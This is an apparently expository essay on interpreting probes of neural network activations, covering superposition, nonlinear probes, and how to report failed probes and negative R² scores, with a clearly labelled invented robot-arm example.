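Even with plenty of data, a linear probe's failure may be weak evidence that the network doesn't represent a feature. A network may store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a linear probe can then fail even though the activations are a linear function of the features. If M uncorrelated features of equal variance share d dimensions, and M is larger than d, the best linear R², averaged over the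 features, is d/M. With 7,680 features in 768 dimensions, this average is 0.1, and an unpenalised probe would need more than about 7,680 examples to score above zero on a typical feature. If only a few features are active at a time, a nonlinear method might still recover them almost exactly.

A well-powered failure seems more informative than a success, but only about linear readability. Probes succeed on untrained networks often enough that a success rules out little. A failure with a working control rules out every linear probe above a stated strength, though the information may still be there in another form.

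### Nonlinear probes as a follow-up

The next step is to try a more flexible probe. Steier used one to predict the average mass of a molecule's atoms, which is a weighted sum of the proportions of each element. Steier had first subtracted from the activations whatever a linear regression on those proportions could predict, so a linear probe should have found no trace of the target. Across six networks, linear ridge probes scored −0.002 or −0.003. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and can fit curved relationships, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same activations.

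A small example shows how both results can be right. Suppose z takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and an activation equals z³. The linear regression of the activation on z predicts 3.4z. Subtracting this prediction leaves −1.2, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and 1.2, which have a correlation of exactly zero with z. But these five values are all different, so a decision tree, which works much like a lookup table, can recover z perfectly.

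Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for such data. That is sensible for Steier's purpose, which was to measure what the activations contain besides composition. But the trees correctly showed that the activations contain information about atomic mass, whereas the ridge score of −0.003 would have wrongly suggested that they lack it. Tello Ayala and colleagues use the term "linear guardedness" for activations from which linear probes cannot recover a concept. Steier's result shows that such activations can still contain information about the concept.

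Sometimes a different form of the target makes a nonlinear probe unnecessary. Garg reassessed a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time. That is below the 80% from a floor that recorded who had placed each disc but ignored all flips. A nonlinear probe reached 89%. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99%. The colour of a disc is the product of two things, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If each takes the values +1 and −1 equally often and independently, their product is uncorrelated with both, so a linear probe can't combine them. (Angles cause similar trouble, because 359 and 1 are neighbouring directions with very different values. Their sine and cosine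 are better targets.)

If a nonlinear probe succeeds, that shows the information is present in the activations, but not that the network did anything to extract it. A flexible enough probe may work out the target itself from whatever the activations retain of the input, as Garg notes in discussing earlier work on probes. Running the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the network gives a fairer comparison. If a nonlinear probe fails, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because flexible probes often need more data. Nonlinear probes therefore need their own positive control, such as a synthetic target made from the product of two directions in the activations.

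If two inputs have identical activations, the information needed to tell them apart is absent. Failed probes can't prove this, because another function might have worked. Steier tested such a case with isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Steier split each network's activations into the part predictable from composition and the remainder, then used a classifier to predict which of two isomers had the larger energy gap. Isomers have the same composition, so the predictable part is identical for both and no probe could use it to separate them. Accuracy from that part on 38,784 pairs was 52.5% for every network, which Steier treats as chance. It may exceed 50% only because one answer was slightly more common. Accuracy from the remainder ranged from 66.5% to 94.6%.

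### Whether the network uses the information

The Othello network also shows why a failed linear probe is poor evidence about whether a network uses a piece of information. In Garg's tests, the network predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions. Whether a move is legal depends on who owns each disc after all the flips, so the network must use that information in some form. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe for black and white might have concluded that the network didn't use it, but this kind of behaviour is stronger evidence than any probe score.

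A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information either. Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised birth-year probe predicted fairly well, but swapping activations along its direction did not bring the model's answers any closer to the other person's decade.

A failed probe gives a researcher no trustworthy direction to alter, but other interventions are still possible. The researcher can, for example, build pairs of inputs that differ only in the target, run both through the network, and copy the entire activation vector at the probed layer and token from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the input the vector came from, the network uses the difference between the two vectors at that point, whether or not a linear probe can read it. If the output never changes over many pairs, that is direct evidence that the variable has no effect through those activations.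 Researchers should then test other tokens and layers before concluding that the network ignores the variable altogether.

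## How to report probes that fail

A failed probe usually appears as one point in a figure or one of many scores in an average. Some researchers report its negative score, while others replace it with a fixed minimum or repeat a comparison without the hard-to-probe targets. This choice can change which layer or model seems to represent a target best.

### Three treatments of a negative score

Tello Ayala and colleagues keep negative scores in their tables and averages. They describe the scores as finite-sample estimates, unlike the population values they derive in theory, which cannot be negative. In five training runs of one network, for example, quadratic probes, which also use products of pairs of activations, scored 0.121, 0.210, 0.071, 0.012 and −0.131 for the same factor. The mean is 0.057 and the standard deviation is 0.127. Replacing the negative score with zero would raise the mean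 to 0.083, and dropping that run would raise it to 0.104. Either change would also hide how much the runs differ in whether the factor is readable at all.

One algorithm, which splits activations into shared and separate parts, did not converge in any of the 30 fits where it had a shared part to remove. Tello Ayala and colleagues mark these fits as nonconverged and leave them unscored instead of giving them a zero. A zero for a factor that the algorithm was supposed to remove would have looked like complete success.

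*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* also reports its negative scores, which fall to −0.469 at the last layer, and interprets them as confirmation that the network reads out its answer nonlinearly. The network's own predictions have an R² of 0.805, so its last layer must contain the information in some form, and a linear score of zero would have supported the same conclusion. The drop below zero shows only how badly the probes predicted. A single dataset could account for it, because −0.469 is a mean over ten datasets and could result from one score of about −4.7 and nine near zero.

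*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* floors its scores at −1 because R² has no lower limit. The study trained a robot-control model, Pi0, on a series of tasks and then altered the scenes, such as by changing the lighting or camera angle. Linear probes predicted the positions of the robot's hand and the object it was handling. Probes trained on ordinary scenes and tested on altered ones scored lower than both those trained and tested on ordinary scenes and those trained and tested on altered scenes in 96.6% of cases for the hand and 92.9% for the object. Training and testing on altered scenes recovered much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information was still there but the original probes' weights no longer fitted it.

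Open symbols in the study's figure show where the floor of −1 applies, but the figure still omits a lot of information. The median score for object position on altered scenes was −1.32 with one set of activations and −3.33 with another. Both medians are below −1, so at least half of the scores in each set would appear at the floor, which hides the difference between the two sets. The text shows this difference by reporting the medians, which must come from the raw scores.

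Vakalis uses probes to compare how accurately two networks, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, predict the state of a simulated robot five steps ahead. The networks have different internal coordinates, so the probes translate their predictions into the same observable quantities. Because a bad probe could distort the comparison, Vakalis repeats it with only the seven quantities for which both networks' probes have an R² of at least 0.7. LeWM's error is 0.457 times TD-MPC2's on all the quantities and 0.395 times on these seven, so badly probed quantities do not explain LeWM's advantage.

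This restriction is reasonable because Vakalis reports the full result alongside it and the outcome is prediction error, not the R² used for selection. The same restriction would be circular in a study of what the networks represent, because every remaining target would have been selected for being well represented. It would also exclude any target that only one network represents.

### One failure among five probes

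Suppose that the probes for five targets at one layer score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and −3.0.

| Treatment of the last score | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Keep −3.0 | −0.28 | 0.40 |
| Floor it at −1 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Clip it at 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Drop it | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The means range from −0.28 to 0.40, although every row uses the same predictions. Suppose the same five targets score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at a second layer, where both the mean and the median are 0.30. The second layer ranks higher if one keeps or floors the failed score, and the first ranks higher if one clips it, drops it or uses the median. The ten individual scores are more informative than any of these summaries. The first layer is slightly better for three targets, slightly worse for the fourth and much worse for the fifth. The next step is to find out why the fifth probe failed.

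Clipping also produces a positive average when there is no signal. If the scores of uninformative probes are normally distributed with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their average is 0.03 after clipping and 0.07 after dropping the negative ones. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the clipped average rises to 0.11. Smaller test sets make scores noisier, so a layer or model with less test data can look better for that reason alone.

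### How omission changes a comparison

Dropping failures is most misleading when different layers fail on different targets. For example, two targets might score 0.5 and 0.1 at layer 4, then 0.5 and −0.1 at layer 8. Dropping the negative score makes the reported average rise from 0.3 to 0.5, even though the second target became harder to decode.

A similar problem affects counts of successful tests. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) probed four layers of a robot-control model, using four datasets and four settings of the target, which gives 16 probes per layer. It reports how many probes passed a permutation test, but only among those with an R² above zero. The counts are 16 out of 16 for layers 7, 15 and 22, and 13 out of 13 for layer 30. Every layer has a 100% success rate, but layer 30's count leaves out three probes. A probe with a negative R² can still pass a permutation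 test, so the full count for layer 30 could be anywhere from 13 to 16 out of 16. Readers can see that probes were left out because the paper gives the denominators, which percentages alone would have hidden.

It is hard to know how often researchers leave out failed probes, since readers can't see what a paper omits. Related evidence comes from statistics, where researchers test methods on simulated data and some fits fail. In *De-meaning Simulation Studies*, Lumley, Williamson and Shaw (2026) compared four ways of estimating the effect of an exposure on a rare outcome when much of the data is missing. One method, generalized raking, failed to converge on 325 of 2,500 simulated datasets. They calculated how often each method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, first counting failed fits as misses and then excluding the datasets on which any method had failed.

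| Method | Failures counted as misses | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized raking | 77% | 88% |
| Multiple imputation | 95% | 94% |

Removing the failures shrinks the gap between the two methods from 18 percentage points to 6. Both methods are then judged on the same datasets, which is fairer than judging each on its own successes, but this common set leaves out the cases that one method handles badly. Similarly, a comparison of layers that keeps only the targets scoring above zero at every layer leaves out those that some layers handle badly, so results for the full set should appear alongside it.

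Some omissions are justified, and readers can judge them if they know the reason and the score. Garg compares probe scores before and after a change in the data, and excludes the smallest of five networks because it had not reliably learned the targets before the change, when its R² was 0.28 ± 0.20. The comparison tests whether a learned representation deteriorates, so including a network that had not reliably learned one would add little.

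Researchers can also omit whole training runs. Tello Ayala and colleagues report five of seven completed runs for their synthetic images, and they added two of the five after seeing test results. They disclose this, keep a run in which their method only partly worked, and warn that the averages do not show that every run succeeded. Readers know to treat the averages with caution, but they would need the other two runs' scores to see whether leaving them out matters. The simplest protection against undisclosed omissions is to list every fit, as Khodagholi and Yousefi do. Their list includes 12 attempts on one predictor, six of which supplied the reported results.

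### When a floor or a median helps

Extreme scores can make a figure unreadable. The image probe discussed earlier scored −58.8 on a new style of scene, and on an axis long enough to include that score, the difference between 0.4 and 0.8 takes up less than 1% of the height. Readers can learn little about the representation from the exact size of such a negative score, so flooring it in a figure often loses nothing important. With a floor of −1, a floored point means that the probe has at least twice the squared error of the baseline.

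Floored scores should not go into an average, because the mean then depends on an arbitrary choice of floor. For the five scores above, a floor of −0.5 gives a mean of 0.22, a floor of −1 gives 0.12 and a floor of −2 gives −0.08. A floor can also hide a change that the figure should show. If a probe improves from −40 to −1.5 during training, a curve floored at −1 is flat. One alternative is to plot 1 − R², the probe's squared error divided by the baseline's, on a logarithmic axis. A score of 0.82 becomes 0.18 and a score of −58.8 becomes 59.8, and both fit on the axis.

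Medians are easier to defend as summaries. Lumley and colleagues object to means because rare outliers can change them by any amount. In one of their examples, a logistic regression on 100 observations has an infinite estimate if the predictor separates the two outcomes perfectly. This has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, so no simulation will show it, but it still means the estimate has no finite mean or variance. The R² of a constant prediction on folds of three examples also has no finite mean or variance, and there extreme values do appear in practice.

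In their simulation with missing data, another of the four methods, inverse probability weighting, always converged but gave an absurdly large estimate for 4.1% of the datasets. Its mean error was −0.23 and its median error was −0.10. The standard deviation of its estimates was 2.22, while a robust measure of spread based on medians was 0.91. The mean made the method look biased, but the median showed that it worked well on most datasets.

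A median can also mislead, because it is unaffected by how badly the worst probes fail. In the five-probe example, it stays at 0.4 if the fourth score also falls to −3.0, although two of the five probes are now useless. This would matter to someone who needs all five targets at once, such as a researcher monitoring a robot's position in every direction. Lumley and colleagues add that the median is unsuitable when the mean itself is the quantity of interest, and that without outliers it needs more repetitions than the mean for the same precision.

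Lumley and colleagues recommend reporting the median with a measure of spread and the coverage of the confidence intervals, and failed fits can count against coverage. The equivalent for probes is to report the median with the numbers of negative and undefined scores. Researchers should choose the summary before seeing the results. Lumley and colleagues favour a standard choice partly because it leaves less room to pick a convenient one, and in the five-probe example the possible summaries range from −0.28 to 0.45.

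### A minimum record

A reader can't tell from R² alone why a probe failed. Khodagholi and Yousefi also list the R² of the training mean beside that of each model they test, which shows whether the model did better than predicting the mean. On their main benchmark, a network scored −0.212 and the training mean scored −0.079. On a smaller dataset, the same network scored −0.324 and the training mean scored −0.764. The network's lower score is the better result, because its squared error was 25% less than the training mean's on the smaller dataset and 12% more on the main benchmark.

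The report should also state how the examples were weighted. In another evaluation by Khodagholi and Yousefi, the network's R² was 0.005 when every measurement had equal weight and −0.329 when every group of related studies had equal weight. They conclude that the sign depended on the weighting rather than the model.

*Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) reports the correlation and the mean absolute error alongside R². It interprets a high correlation with a low R² as a sign that the predictions have the right direction but the wrong scale. A constant offset could also cause this pattern, so the spread ratio k and the offset b are worth reporting too. The study treats a negative correlation as a failure of the encoding, but an uninformative probe will also have a slightly negative correlation about half the time.

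The spread ratio can be informative by itself. In one of Khodagholi and Yousefi's evaluations, the network's predictions had a standard deviation of 0.0072 and the true values had one of 0.4028, a ratio of 0.018. Even if predictions that vary this little correlated perfectly with the true values, the correlation would add at most 0.036 to R². If such a model beats a constant by more than that, its average prediction must be closer to the test mean than the constant is.

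The next table shows the minimum to report for a failed probe, filled in with a made-up example. The network controls a robot arm that lifts boxes of different masses, and its input includes the torques of the arm's motors. The probe is trained to predict a box's mass from the activations at layer 12 while the arm is holding the box.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| n, m and d | 8,000 training frames, 2,000 test frames, 1,024 dimensions |
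| Independent units | 400 training episodes and 100 test episodes, with one box in each |
| Target in the training data | Mean 500 g, variance 22,500 g² (standard deviation 150 g) |
| Target in the test data | Mean 440 g, variance 14,400 g² (standard deviation 120 g) |
| R² formula and baseline | One minus the ratio of squared errors, with the test-mean baseline |
| Split and pooling | Trained on Monday's episodes and tested on Tuesday's; one test set, every frame weighted equally |
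| Ridge penalty | 21 values of α from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴; cross-validation grouped by training episode selected 10 |
| Raw R² | −0.30 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.08, from resampling test episodes) |
| R² of the training mean | −0.25 |
| Correlation (r) | 0.08 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.28) |
| Spread ratio (k) and offset (b) | 0.35 and 0.48 |
| Control with a known variable | Width of the box, also fixed within an episode: R² 0.74 |
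| Control with the raw input | Mass predicted from the motor torques: R² 0.62 |
| Control with planted signals | Strength 0.2: detected in 95 of 100 runs in high-variance directions and 22 of 100 in low-variance directions |
| Undefined scores and failed fits | None for mass. Among eleven other targets, one constant test target (table height) and one failed fit (infinite activations) |

A paper with hundreds of probes can use a data file with one row per probe instead of hundreds of such tables. Vakalis, for example, records the selected penalties in the study's released configuration files. The sizes, split, formula and penalty grid are usually the same for every probe, so researchers can state them once instead of in every row. If the number of folds differs between cases, it belongs in each row. The robot study uses five folds grouped by scene, but four of its test conditions have only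 four scenes, too few for five such folds.

### Reading the invented record

A reader can use the entries to check the score and split it into its components. By the three-term identity, R² is 2 × 0.08 × 0.35 − 0.35² − 0.48², which is −0.30. The offset accounts for −0.23, because Tuesday's boxes were lighter but the average prediction was 498 g, almost the same as Monday's average mass. The other −0.07 comes from predictions that vary by about 42 g with hardly any relation to the true mass. Correcting the intercept and scale would raise R² only to r², or about 0.01, so the probe would not be useful even if it were well calibrated.

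The controls rule out several other explanations. Box width has as many independent values as mass, and its high score shows that the files, labels and split work for a target of this kind. The torques predict mass fairly well, so the network's input contains information about mass.

| The record supports | The record does not support |
|---|---|
| On Tuesday's recordings, a tuned linear probe of layer 12 predicted the mass of a held box no better than Monday's average mass did. | Mass cannot be decoded from the network. |
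| A linear signal that explains 20% or more of the variance is unlikely in the high-variance directions of layer 12. Weaker signals, signals in low-variance directions and nonlinear ones remain possible. | The network does not represent mass. |
| The probe did not test whether the robot's movements depend on mass. | The network ignores weight when it lifts a box. |

The first overclaim extends a result about one layer and one kind of probe to the whole network and every possible decoder. The second ignores the low detection rate in low-variance directions, where the procedure would have missed a signal of strength 0.2 about four times in five. To support the third, the researchers would need to test behaviour, for example by changing the torque readings to those of a heavier box, keeping the camera images the same and checking whether the arm moves differently.
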